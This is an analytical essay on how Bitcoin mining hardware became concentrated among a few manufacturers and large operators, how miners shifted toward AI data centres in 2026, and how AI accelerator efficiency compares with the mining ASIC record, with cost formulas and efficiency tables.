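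Yu and Wentzlaff modelled a collection of specialized chips over the next eight process nodes, from 3 nm to A1.8 (1.8 ångströms, or 0.18 nm). To keep performance growing as it did in the past, designers would have to make chips at least 78 times as large by the last node, and manufacturing costs would rise at least 117-fold. Few customers would pay that much, so performance would probably grow more slowly.

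Designers could stack several layers of silicon, which adds area without making the chip wider. Each layer adds heat in the same space, but Yu and Wentzlaff calculate that liquid cooling could handle the heat from a limited number of layers. They also suggest making chips slightly less specialized, so that one adjustable circuit can do several jobs that would otherwise each need a separate circuit. This saves area on a phone chip with dozens of specialized parts, but it wouldn't help a mining chip, which does only one job.

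The study covers chips in general and doesn't include a forecast in J/TH. It matters for mining because manufacturers have been saving electricity by using more silicon, running more chips at lower voltages. If silicon stops getting cheaper, each joule saved this way will cost more. Yu and Wentzlaff also expect people to keep chips longer as progress slows. At the pace before 2016, a two-year-old mining machine used more than ten times as much electricity per hash as a new one. At the pace since 2020, the ratio is about 1.4, and a miner with cheap power can afford to keep the older machine.

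## 2013 to 2026: how mining came to depend on a few manufacturers and large operators

Most of the companies that competed to build better mining chips disappeared as the gains slowed. Taylor counted more than 37 attempts to build mining ASICs by 2017. In June 2024, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that three manufacturers, Bitmain (82%), MicroBT (15%) and Canaan (2.1%), had made over 99% of the machines in use at the mining firms it surveyed, measured by hash rate. The 46 firms had most of their machines in the United States, so the shares in Russia or China could be quite different.

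### How the other manufacturers dropped out

The first ASICs were so profitable that venture capitalists began funding start-ups, many of which employed chip industry veterans. Two of these were HashFast in San Francisco and CoinTerra in Austin. BitFury had a head start of several months over their 28 nm chips. A large data centre company had paid BitFury's design costs and received its first 40,000 chips, which at 2.5 GH/s each could compute 100 TH/s, compared with about 60 TH/s for the whole network in April 2013. Taylor writes that the scale of BitFury's deployment surprised HashFast and CoinTerra and contributed to their failure. CoinTerra filed for bankruptcy in January 2015. KnCMiner, which had reached 28 nm before either of them, did the same in May 2016.

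BitFury and Bitmain both survived to make 16 nm chips, but by 2024 BitFury was one of several small manufacturers that together accounted for 0.9% of the surveyed hash rate. The companies that did better mostly had roots in the early industry. Canaan grew out of Avalon, the company that delivered the first ASIC machine to a customer. MicroBT's founder, Yang Zuoxing, had designed chips for Bitmain.

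Intel tried to enter the market in April 2022 with a chip called Blockscale, which it rated at 26 J/TH. This was more efficient than Bitmain's S19 Pro from 2020, at 29.5 J/TH, but three months later Bitmain began shipping the S19 XP, at 21.5 J/TH. Bitcoin's price also fell by more than half before the end of the year, and few miners were buying machines. Intel discontinued Blockscale in April 2023, saying that it wanted to concentrate on its main business. It had far more money and engineers than any mining start-up, but mining was a small and unpredictable market for a company of its size.

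The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance named three newer manufacturers that were gaining orders and backing from established miners: Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto, the mining business of the payments company Block. Bitdeer has got the furthest. Its A4 machines are about as efficient as Bitmain's best, and its own mining capacity reached 73 EH/s in June 2026, according to a monthly digest by the Chinese crypto news service 吴说 (2026). That is about 8% of the network, although some of it may run on other companies' chips.

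Auradine and Proto are harder to classify. Auradine's most efficient machines still weren't available in April 2026. Proto won an early order in 2024, when the American mining company Core Scientific agreed to buy chips for about 15 EH/s of mining capacity. But Core Scientific has since moved most of its business to AI data centres, and its mining revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 66% lower than a year earlier. New manufacturers can no longer count on the big American miners they hoped to sell to.

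### Mask costs

A manufacturer has to pay for a chip's masks before it can sell any machines. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee and colleagues, 2017), a study of chip development costs that Taylor co-wrote, put a set of masks at about $290,000 for a 130 nm chip and $5.7 million for a 16 nm chip. These are typical prices, and some companies may have paid less. ASICMiner raised only about $160,000 from its share sale, so it must have found cheaper masks for its 130 nm chip or had other funding.

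The masks cost the same for a thousand machines as for a million. If a manufacturer sold 10,000 machines with a 16 nm chip, the masks would add $570 to the cost of each, more than a quarter of the $2,100 price of an Antminer S9. With 500,000 machines, they would add about $11. A serious design error can also force the manufacturer to buy some or all of the masks again, which a large company can survive more easily than a small one.

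Xie and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when a custom chip is worth its design cost, which they call the two-for-two rule. Suppose a company would spend T to do some computing on existing hardware, and a new chip costs N to design but makes the computing S times cheaper. The chip saves money if T ÷ S + N is less than T, or:

T > N × S ÷ (S − 1)

If the chip halves the cost (S = 2), T has to be at least twice N, which gives the rule its name. The first ASICs saved much more. With a tenfold saving and masks at $290,000, a chip would pay off for anyone who expected to spend more than about $320,000 on mining. A chip that is only 1.25 times as cost-effective as its predecessor, with masks at $5.7 million, needs at least $28.5 million of spending. That minimum is almost 90 times as high, even before counting engineers' salaries and design software. Higher mask costs account for a factor of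 about 20, and smaller gains in cost-effectiveness account for the rest.

### Priority at the factory

The contract factories that make mining chips, mainly TSMC's and Samsung's, have limited capacity on their newest processes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists access to these factories among the main barriers for new manufacturers, along with capital and technical expertise.

Miners order heavily when bitcoin's price is high and may stop buying a few months later, while a phone manufacturer needs new chips every year. Chip factories therefore have good reason to ask mining companies for money in advance and to put customers with large, regular orders first. This helps Bitmain, which can spread its orders over many buyers and has a long record with its suppliers. A start-up has to reserve factory capacity before it knows whether its design works. If it waits, its chip may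 be out of date by the time the factory can make it.

### Why the first machines earned so much

Taylor's estimate that a machine mined 57% of its lifetime coins in its first three months follows from the average growth in difficulty. With growth of 13.7% every two weeks, a machine that mined one coin in its first two weeks would mine 1 ÷ 1.137 = 0.88 coins in the next two, then 0.77, and so on. If difficulty grows by a factor of g every two weeks, the share of its lifetime coins that a machine mines in its first n two-week periods is:

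share = 1 − 1 ÷ gⁿ

Three months contain about 6.5 two-week periods, so the number of coins the machine mines per period would fall by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.137^6.5, or 57%, in that time. Over its whole life, the machine would mine about eight times as many coins as in its first two weeks.

A two-week delay therefore reduced the number of coins a buyer's machine would mine over its lifetime by 12%, and a three-month delay reduced it by 57%. According to Taylor, this is why large mining companies negotiated to receive the first batches. Smaller customers got the same machines later, when they were worth much less. The large companies could then use their extra earnings to buy the next generation early too.

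Difficulty has grown much more slowly since Taylor's article. Difficulty closely follows the network's hash rate, so the table below applies his formula to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's hash rate figures. The hash rate was 2.4 EH/s at the end of 2016, 142.7 at the end of 2020 and 795.7 at the end of 2024.

| Period | Growth per year | Coins mined in first 3 months | Coins mined in first year | Time to mine half |
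|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to mid-2017 (Taylor's average) | 28× | 57% | 96% | 2.5 months |
| End of 2016 to end of 2020 | 2.8× | 23% | 64% | 8 months |
| End of 2020 to end of 2024 | 1.5× | 10% | 35% | 19 months |

Like Taylor's calculation, the table leaves out the halvings of the block reward. Spreading them evenly over time would raise the first-quarter share for the last period from 10% to 14%. The table also assumes that the owner never unplugs the machine, which makes the shares for later periods too low. Even so, the change is large. At the 2021 to 2024 rate, a two-week delay reduces a machine's lifetime coins by less than 2%.

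Slower growth also makes it worthwhile to keep machines longer. At Taylor's average growth rate, an owner lost little by discarding a machine after a year, but at the later rate the machine would still have 65% of its coins left to mine. Block says it designed its Proto machine to last ten years, instead of the usual three or four, with parts that owners can replace.

### Manufacturers that mine for themselves

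A manufacturer can avoid shipping delays by running its own machines, as ASICMiner did from the start. Taylor gives three reasons why this became common. A company that builds the chip, the machine and the data centre can design them together, without allowing for each customer's voltage, climate or customs rules. It can also start mining without first packaging machines or helping customers set them up. Finally, it doesn't need to spend time tuning a chip to match the exact specifications it promised buyers.

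A manufacturer that mines can also keep machines instead of selling them. It will tend to keep them when it expects them to earn more than buyers are offering, so buyers have reason to be cautious when new machines suddenly become plentiful. But it may sell anyway, because selling brings in money immediately and leaves the buyer with the risk that bitcoin's price will fall, or because it lacks enough cheap electricity to run everything it makes.

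Yang said in a 2026 speech, summarized by 吴说, that gross margins on mining machines at the industry's peaks had fallen from 80–90% in 2017 to 20–30% in 2025. A machine that sells for $2,100 costs $210 to $420 to make at the 2017 margins and $1,470 to $1,680 at the 2025 margins. Margins fell even though Bitmain still dominated the market. One likely reason is that new machines also compete with those already running, which miners can often keep for another year because efficiency now improves slowly.

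### Manufacturers, operators and pools

Bitcoin mining involves three markets with very different levels of concentration. Manufacturers build the machines, operators own and run them, and pools combine the hash rate of many operators. People who call mining "centralized" often don't say which of these they mean.

Pools exist because mining income is irregular. By late 2010, a single high-end graphics card took several months on average to find a block, and an unlucky owner could wait much longer. Members of a pool work on the same block and share the reward. The pool's server sends them work with two targets, Bitcoin's real one and an easier one. Hashes that meet only the easier target can't produce a block, but they show how much work each member has done, so the pool can pay members in proportion.

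The pool usually decides which payments go into a block, so a few large pools could refuse to process certain people's payments. In the second half of 2024, Foundry had 35.8% of the network's hash rate, Antpool 19.5%, ViaBTC 13.5% and F2Pool 9.4%, a total of 78%. The true concentration was probably higher, because some apparently independent pools use another pool's choice of payments. But a pool doesn't own its members' machines, so members can move to another pool almost at once if it misbehaves. Newer software, such as the Stratum V2 protocol, also lets miners choose the payments themselves.

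There are many more operators than manufacturers. The 49 firms in the Cambridge survey had about 48% of the network's hash rate, or roughly 1% each on average. Some operators are far bigger. Bitdeer mined 990 bitcoins in June 2026, about 7% of the month's new coins, and the American company CleanSpark mined 614, about 4.5%.

A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 American antitrust guidelines call a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated. Manufacturers score about 6,950 on the Cambridge figures, and pools about 2,000. No complete list of operators exists, but if none has more than 10% of the network, their score can't be above 1,000.

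Concentration among manufacturers is also the hardest for miners to escape. An operator can change pools in minutes, but it would have to buy a new fleet to stop using Bitmain's machines. It may also depend on the manufacturer for firmware, the software that controls a machine's speed and voltage. In the Cambridge survey, machines running the manufacturer's firmware produced 44% of the hash rate, and the rest ran firmware from other companies or from the miners themselves. The markets for machines and pools are linked, since Bitmain founded Antpool.

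### The fall in hash rate in 2026

Bitcoin's difficulty fell 20%, from a record 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025 to 124.93 trillion by mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). By late July it had recovered only to 126.23 trillion, and the hash rate was about 868 EH/s, down from more than 1,000 in late 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). The fall in difficulty was the third-deepest since ASICs replaced graphics cards.

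Difficulty then rose again, to 148.36 trillion in October, but didn't reach its old peak. By 7 November it had been below that peak for 374 days, ten days longer than after the 2011 crash and four months longer than after China's 2021 mining ban. It fell by about 9% in mid-November. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that it rose by 7.61% to 145.09 trillion on 27 November, which left it 7% below the peak.

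The rise came at a bad time for miners. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that a petahash per second (PH/s) of mining capacity earned $19.04 a day on 6 December, 27% less than the previous record low a week earlier. Difficulty hadn't changed that week, so almost all of the drop must have come from bitcoin's price.

We can work out which machines still cover their electricity. A fleet with a speed of 1 PH/s draws as many kilowatts as its efficiency in J/TH, so:

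break-even electricity price per kWh = daily revenue per PH/s ÷ (24 × J/TH)

Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP uses 13.5 J/TH and breaks even when electricity costs 5.9 cents per kWh. The older S19K Pro uses 23 J/TH and breaks even at about 3.5 cents. Belov calculates that at 5 cents, the S21 XP earns 77 cents a day after electricity, while the S19K Pro loses about a dollar. The median firm in the 2024 Cambridge survey paid 4.5 cents. At that price, a machine has to use less than 17.6 J/TH to cover its electricity, and the Antminer S21, a leading machine in early 2024, uses 17.5. Slow growth in mining difficulty may have kept machines in use longer, but a fall in bitcoin's price can still make them unprofitable early.

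On 6 December, the next adjustment looked likely to cut mining difficulty by 6.59%, which would raise daily revenue to about $20.40 per PH/s if nothing else changed. The S19K Pro would still lose money with electricity at 5 cents per kWh.

### From mining to AI data centres

While mining income fell, many operators found a better use for their electricity in high-performance computing, which includes AI. In the Cambridge survey of June 2024, less than 0.5% of firms' power capacity went to such computing. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific earned 83% of its revenue from housing other companies' high-performance computers. Its own mining brought in $21.5 million and made a gross loss of $12.2 million.

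Other operators have signed long leases. CleanSpark agreed to lease a site in Georgia with 175 MW of capacity for computing equipment to a technology company for 20 years, for about $6.6 billion. That comes to about $215 per megawatt-hour if the tenant uses the full capacity all the time. Galaxy Digital expects more than $1 billion a year from leasing 526 MW at Helios, a former mining site in Texas, to the AI cloud company CoreWeave, or at least $217 per megawatt-hour. By comparison, an S21 XP earned $94 per megawatt-hour from mining in July 2026, when CleanSpark's lease was in the news and mining revenue was about $30.60 a day per PH/s. By 6 December, the same machine earned $59.

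The difference in profit is smaller than these figures suggest, because an AI data centre costs far more to build than a mining site. The mining company TeraWulf, for example, plans to borrow about $3.5 billion for a Kentucky site it has leased to Anthropic. The lease should bring in about $19 billion over 20 years. But a mining operator must buy its own machines and replace them every few years, while in a lease like CleanSpark's the tenant normally supplies the computers.

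AI doesn't explain the timing of the fall in hash rate very well. CleanSpark won't begin handing over capacity in Georgia until late 2027, and Galaxy had delivered only 133 of the 526 MW by July 2026. Hash rate also recovered in the autumn, reaching a seven-day average of 1,033 EH/s on 23 November. In late November it was still about 8% lower than a year earlier, the first annual fall since 2021. The blockchain analysis company Glassnode attributed the annual fall to bitcoin's lower price and poor mining revenue, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). The AI leases may affect future hash rate more, because operators have less reason to buy new mining machines for sites they plan to convert.

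The leases show that the miners' land, buildings and above all their grid connections, which can take years to get, have kept their value. AI companies want these assets but have no use for mining ASICs. The miner MARA is buying a site in Texas that should get its first gigawatt from the grid by October 2027 and a second by April 2028. In Quebec, Keel Infrastructure plans to combine the power allocations of three mining sites into one 96 MW data centre. It has already had the power reclassified from mining to AI and high-performance computing, but still needs the approval of a provincial ministry. Investors seem to value such assets highly. Bitcoin fell about 46% in the year to July 2026, while the shares of some listed miners rose more than 430%.

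In 2013, chips were scarce, and anyone with an early ASIC could make money almost anywhere, even with expensive electricity. By 2024, 47% of the firms in the Cambridge survey said a lack of places to install machines seriously limited their growth, slightly more than the 45% that said the same of logistical problems such as late or scarce machines. Slower progress in chips probably contributed to this, since older machines can stay profitable at a site with cheap power. But the recent rise in the value of power came from outside mining, and it doesn't help every miner. A remote site with an unreliable supply may be fine for mining, which can stop at any moment, but unsuitable for AI.

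MARA's chief executive, Fred Thiel, says AI data centres earn much more per unit of electricity than mining does. He plans to keep mining at the company's sites only until it converts them. Yang suggests putting mining machines inside AI data centres, where they could run whenever the AI computers leave power unused.

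## 2015 to 2026: AI accelerators measured against the mining record

As early as 2016, Taylor and three colleagues applied the lessons of mining hardware to AI. They modelled data centres full of custom chips, much like Bitcoin mines, for mining Bitcoin and Litecoin, converting videos between formats and running neural networks. For neural networks, they calculated that a custom chip's total cost of ownership per operation would be 199 times lower than a GPU's.

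Xie and colleagues give the figures behind this forecast:

| | Nvidia Tesla K20X (GPU) | Modelled 28 nm ASIC server |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second | 0.26 | 235 |
| Power | 225 W | 1,811 W |
| Cost | $3,300 | $2,538 |
| Assumed lifetime | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Watts per trillion operations per second | 865 | 7.7 |
| Cost per trillion operations per second | $12,692 | $10.80 |
| Total cost of ownership per trillion operations per second | $8,499 | $42.60 |

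The GPU column contains a mistake, because the total cost of ownership can't be lower than the purchase price it includes. With the purchase price alone, the ratio would be about 300 instead of 199.

The ASIC design followed DaDianNao, a 2014 research chip that stored a network's weights in dense on-chip memory and linked several chips to hold larger networks. Keeping the weights on the chip avoided most of the off-chip memory access that slows a GPU. But the original DaDianNao had only 36 MB of this memory, so storing a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take almost 4,000 chips.

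Most of the predicted energy saving came from the GPU's poor utilization. *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2024), puts the K20X's peak at 3.94 trillion operations per second, so the 0.26 trillion in the table is 7% of the peak. At its peak, the K20X would have used 57 W per trillion operations per second, about 7 times as much as the ASIC instead of 112 times. A better GPU, or better software for the same one, could therefore remove much of the ASIC's advantage.

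The two-for-two rule compares a chip's design cost with what its owner would otherwise spend on computing. By this rule, a 199-fold saving strongly favored building a chip, because a company would come out ahead once its planned GPU spending slightly exceeded the design cost. Xie and colleagues gave two estimates for the cost of masks for a 28 nm chip, about $1.5 million and $2.25 million. They also warned against using the newest node too early. Across the four applications, 16 nm became the best choice only when spending reached an average of $6.36 billion.

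### Google's first TPU

Google had already built such a chip, the first TPU, which it announced in May 2016 after using it in its data centres to run trained networks. The main part of the TPU was a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that passed numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip used each number many times after fetching it. The TPU did up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 40 W, or 0.43 W per trillion operations per second. The modelled ASIC, also at 28 nm, needed 18 times as much, although the TPU used shorter numbers and its figure leaves out the rest of the server.

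*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first TPU had 30 times the performance per watt of GPUs of its day and 80 times that of CPUs. These are Google's most favourable figures, because they leave out the power used by the host server that feeds data to the chip. Xie and colleagues report an advantage of 14 to 16 times over Nvidia's K80 when whole servers are included. Both chips were 28 nm, so better transistors don't explain the difference. Part of it came from the TPU's use of 8-bit whole numbers where the GPU used 32-bit numbers.

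The TPU's success prompted many imitators. Intel bought two neural-network chip start-ups within four months, and venture capitalists put $1.5 billion into 45 others over 18 months. Sceptics expected a chip designed around the networks of 2016 to go out of date quickly, as an Ethash machine did when Ethereum stopped mining. The networks did change. Transformers made up 21% of Google's neural-network work 15 months after the paper that introduced them, 60% by 2022 and 74% in 2026, while recurrent networks, an older type, almost disappeared.

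But the TPU's design stayed much the same. Jouppi and colleagues, who work at Google, write that the block diagram of the 2017 TPU v2 still describes every training TPU through Ironwood, the 2025 model. The neural networks it runs all consist mainly of matrix multiplications, and the TPU is programmable enough to handle the parts that change. Google designed one component, the SparseCore, for recommendation systems, which look up small entries in huge tables, and later also used it to exchange data between chips running transformers.

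### How GPUs caught up

Nvidia responded by putting similar matrix hardware in its GPUs. An ordinary GPU instruction does one multiplication and one addition. Dally calculates that this arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules at 16 bits, while fetching and decoding the instruction and collecting its inputs takes another 30, so only about 5% of the energy goes into arithmetic.

The matrix instruction Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017 does 64 multiply-adds at once. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the overhead adds 22%, so each multiply-add takes about 2.1 picojoules instead of 31.5. These energies are for an old 45 nm process, but the 15-fold ratio matters more than the absolute values. A later instruction for 8-bit numbers reduced the overhead to 16%.

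This was the same kind of gain that mining ASICs had made over GPUs, and it left rival chips less room to improve on GPUs. A chip that eliminated the remaining overhead would save at most 18% of the energy of a 16-bit matrix instruction.

We can now compare the 2016 forecast with a recent GPU. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second at 1,000 W, or 0.44 W per trillion. The modelled ASIC's 7.7 W looks terrible beside this, but several corrections are needed:

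| Step | B200 GPU | Modelled ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures, 16-bit | 0.44 W | 7.7 W |
| Add servers, networking and cooling for the GPU | 0.89 W | 7.7 W |
| Assume the GPU reaches 40% of its peak | 2.2 W | 7.7 W |
| Move the ASIC from 28 nm to 4 nm | 2.2 W | 2.6 W |

The doubling in the second row comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database by the research group Epoch AI, which puts an AI data centre's power at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The 40% is close to what Meta reported for training its Llama 3 models. The last row uses Dally's estimate that better manufacturing processes made a threefold difference between 28 nm and 4 nm.

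After these corrections, the two are about equal. The comparison still slightly favors the ASIC because it assumes the ASIC always reaches its full speed. The B200 would need only about 0.6 W with 4-bit numbers, but a modern ASIC could use shorter numbers too. The forecast was right that neural networks would justify custom hardware, but it didn't account for GPUs being able to adopt most of the same improvements and still run other programs, which wasn't possible with Bitcoin.

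### FLOP per joule from 2012 to 2026

The table below gives peak efficiency in trillions of operations per joule, calculated from manufacturers' stated speeds and rated power unless noted. It excludes the doubled speeds that manufacturers sometimes advertise by assuming that half of a network's weights are zero and that the chip can skip them (sparsity).

| Chip | Year | Node | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
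|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 225 W | 0.018 (32-bit) | – | – |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 300 W | 0.07 | – | – |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 300 W | 0.42 | – | – |
| Google TPU v2 | 2017 | 16 nm | 280 W | 0.16 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 7 nm | 310 W | 0.83 | 1.7 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 400 W | 0.78 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
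| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 5 nm | about 500 W | 1.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 3 nm | about 960 W | 2.4 | 4.8 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Amazon doesn't publish the power of its chips, so the Trainium2 figure is an outside estimate. The Ironwood figure is based on TPU v2's rated power and the increase that Jouppi and colleagues report. For Rubin, the speeds come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* and the power from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* also lists a faster setting that draws about 2,300 W. If the speeds are for that setting, all three of Rubin's figures would be about a fifth lower.

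Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin when running trained models, compared with 35 quadrillion when training them. The table uses the lower figure because Nvidia achieves the higher one partly by compressing data as the chip works.

At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 but draws 1.8 times as much power, so it is no more efficient. At 8 and 4 bits, it is more than twice as efficient. Nvidia chose to put more of the new transistors into short formats, so the 16-bit figures reflect its priorities more than the limits of 3 nm chips. Amazon seems to have made a similar choice with Trainium3, which has nearly twice the 8-bit speed of Trainium2 but almost the same 16-bit speed.

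The rate of progress depends heavily on which columns we compare. If Rubin's start date is September 2026, when Nvidia was beginning to ship it, the doubling times are:

| Comparison | Gain in efficiency | Months elapsed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to Rubin, both at 16 bits | 5.3× | 111 | 46 months |
| A100 to Rubin, both at 8 bits | 6.2× | 76 | 29 months |
| V100 to Rubin, best format of each | 47× | 111 | 20 months |
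| Bitcoin mining machines, 2016 to 2026 | 10× | 118 | 35 months |

At a fixed number format, AI chips have improved at roughly the same pace as mining machines did over the past decade, faster at 8 bits and slower at 16. They improved clearly faster than mining machines only when they switched to formats with fewer bits. The 16-bit comparison starts after Nvidia introduced matrix instructions, so it excludes the sixfold jump from the P100 to the V100 in about a year. Those instructions accounted for most of that jump, which resembles the one mining made when ASICs arrived but was much smaller.

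Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a faster trend, with efficiency doubling every two years, over a longer period that includes the introduction of matrix instructions. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% but puts the doubling time at 2.7 years. Those two figures are inconsistent, since growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about two years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year. The slower figure fits Nvidia's recent chips better. Epoch AI says the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which came out a little over four years earlier.

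Google's chips come closest to the 40% trend. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, their 16-bit efficiency rose about 15-fold in eight years, or 40% a year. But TPU v2 had less than half the efficiency of Nvidia's V100, released the same year, so Google was partly catching up. By 2025 the two companies had reached almost the same 16-bit efficiency with quite different designs.

Huawei also matched Nvidia in efficiency when it released the Ascend 910, but American export controls then cut it off from TSMC's factories. In 2025, outside estimates put its CloudMatrix system of 384 newer chips at about 0.54 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, less than half the figure for Nvidia's comparable system.

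### Format, design, node and memory

Dally divides a 5,000-fold increase in the speed of Nvidia's chips, from the K20X to the B200, into separate factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32× |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing, 28 nm to 4 nm | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× |
| Twice the chip area | 2× |

Together, the factors multiply to a 4,800-fold gain in performance. The B200 uses about four times as much power as the K20X, so Dally puts the gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold. The gain is about half that for networks that can't use sparsity.

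Better manufacturing accounted for only a factor of 3 in the 4,800-fold improvement in AI accelerators, whereas better transistors accounted for most of the improvement in mining ASICs. AI accelerators also gained from using shorter numbers, which miners could not do. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers shrinks the multiplier by more than half.

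But a change of format gives a gain only once, much as AsicBoost did for miners. Halving a 4-bit format leaves 2 bits, or four possible values per number. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from shorter formats were gone by 2025, with little or no room to go below the 4 or 8 bits that are common today. Dally is more optimistic and expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, better number formats and less movement of data.

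He is optimistic partly because Nvidia tested a tiny 5 nm research chip that did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about ten times as many as the B200. It did so at 0.46 volts, the lowest voltage at which it worked, and with half of one set of inputs equal to zero. Like mining chips, it is also far slower at low voltage. Its clock ranges from 152 MHz to 1,760 MHz depending on the voltage.

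Comparing chips at 16 bits separates the design factor from the change in number format. TSMC's advertised savings would improve efficiency about 5.5-fold between 16 nm and 3 nm, and Nvidia's 16-bit efficiency rose 5.3-fold from the V100 to Rubin. Better transistors could therefore explain all of the gain, which would make the specialization return about 1. Dally credits manufacturing with much less, which would leave a factor of about 2 for design. Under either estimate, design has added little to 16-bit efficiency since matrix instructions arrived. For the years before that, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a specialization return of up to 6 for neural networks on FPGAs.

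Dally's list omits memory because peak speed doesn't depend on it, but memory limits how much of that peak a real program can use. Jouppi and colleagues report that memory bandwidth per TPU rose about 10-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, while peak speed rose 50-fold at 16 bits and 100-fold in each chip's fastest number format. To reach its peak, TPU v2 had to do 66 operations on each byte it fetched from memory, while Ironwood has to do 316 at 16 bits and 632 at 8 bits.

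TPU 8t, Google's newest training chip, continues this trend. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that it has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood because it uses cheaper, slower memory. To reach the 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second given in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the 8t would have to do almost 2,000 operations for each byte it reads from memory. A training run may be able to do that many, but a model answering a single user can't do nearly as many.

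Patel and Singh warn that peak operations per watt don't predict the energy a real service uses, and Google's data support this. Google estimated the emissions per operation that its chips actually performed. With the same electricity supply, these emissions are proportional to the energy used, so their fall from 712 to 195 grams of carbon dioxide per 10¹⁸ operations between TPU v5p and Ironwood means a 3.7-fold gain in delivered efficiency. Peak operations per watt rose 5.6-fold between the same two chips.

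Efficiency is also lower for a whole site than for a chip. NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips and a total 16-bit peak of 160 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with 2.2 trillion for the chip alone. At 40% utilization and the same power, the site would manage about 0.64 trillion.

### Did TPUs get past the accelerator wall?

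Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that specialized chips soon come to depend on better transistors, a limit they call the "Accelerator Wall". Jouppi and colleagues say that TPUs have "hurdled" it. Their main evidence is a 3,600-fold increase in the peak speed of TPU supercomputers over eight years.

Much of this increase is irrelevant to the argument. A supercomputer with Ironwood chips has 36 times as many chips as one with TPU v2. The remaining factor of 100 is per chip, and some of it comes from higher power use, so Google puts the efficiency gain at about 29 times. That figure counts 8-bit operations for Ironwood and 16-bit ones for TPU v2, which accounts for a factor of two. Without that difference, the gain is about 15 times.

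Dividing this by the same 5.5-fold gain from better transistors leaves a factor of 2.7 for design. That is more than the factor of 1.6 that mining machines gained from everything except new nodes over a slightly longer period, but most of the improvement still came from manufacturing. With Dally's smaller estimate for manufacturing, the design factor would be about 5. The TPU record shows that a specialized design can stay useful while its workload changes, but it is much weaker evidence that design can keep improving efficiency once manufacturing slows down.

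### What newer nodes add to AI performance

*Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses a simple model to estimate how much faster an AI chip becomes when only its transistors improve. The model divides a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays such as waiting for an earlier result:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share limited by bandwidth ÷ bandwidth gain + share limited by arithmetic ÷ arithmetic gain + share limited by delays ÷ delay gain)

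Going from 12 nm to 3 nm lets designers fit 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and run it 2.165 times as fast, for a combined gain of 14.5 times. The model assumes that memory bandwidth doesn't improve, because chips made at old and new nodes can use the same memory. Delays improve only slowly as area increases, for example in proportion to its square root.

For a language model, the article puts 64% of the time in arithmetic, 26% in memory access and 10% in delays. The speedup is then:

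1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

From 7 nm to 3 nm, the same model gives a factor of only 1.45. Even if arithmetic took no time, the 12 nm to 3 nm figure would rise only to about 3.3, because the program would still have to wait for memory. A mining chip spends nearly all its time on arithmetic, so the formula would give it the full 14.5. New nodes should therefore help AI chips less than mining chips unless memory improves too.

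The article tests the model on Nvidia's V100 and A100 with six standard AI programs. The model predicts speedups of 1.8 to 2.4, while the measured speedups were 1.2 to 2.2. The prediction was exactly right for one program and too high for the other five. The largest error was for a recommendation system, with a predicted speedup of 1.8 and a measured one of 1.2. Delays take up most of that program's running time, and the test had set them to zero.

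This is a reasonable check of the formula, but not of the claim about nodes. The test used the two chips' actual bandwidths, which differ by a factor of 1.7, while the forecast holds bandwidth constant. Manufacturers usually improve memory with each new generation. The 2.9 is also a gain in speed for a chip of fixed size, so it can't be compared directly with a gain in operations per joule.

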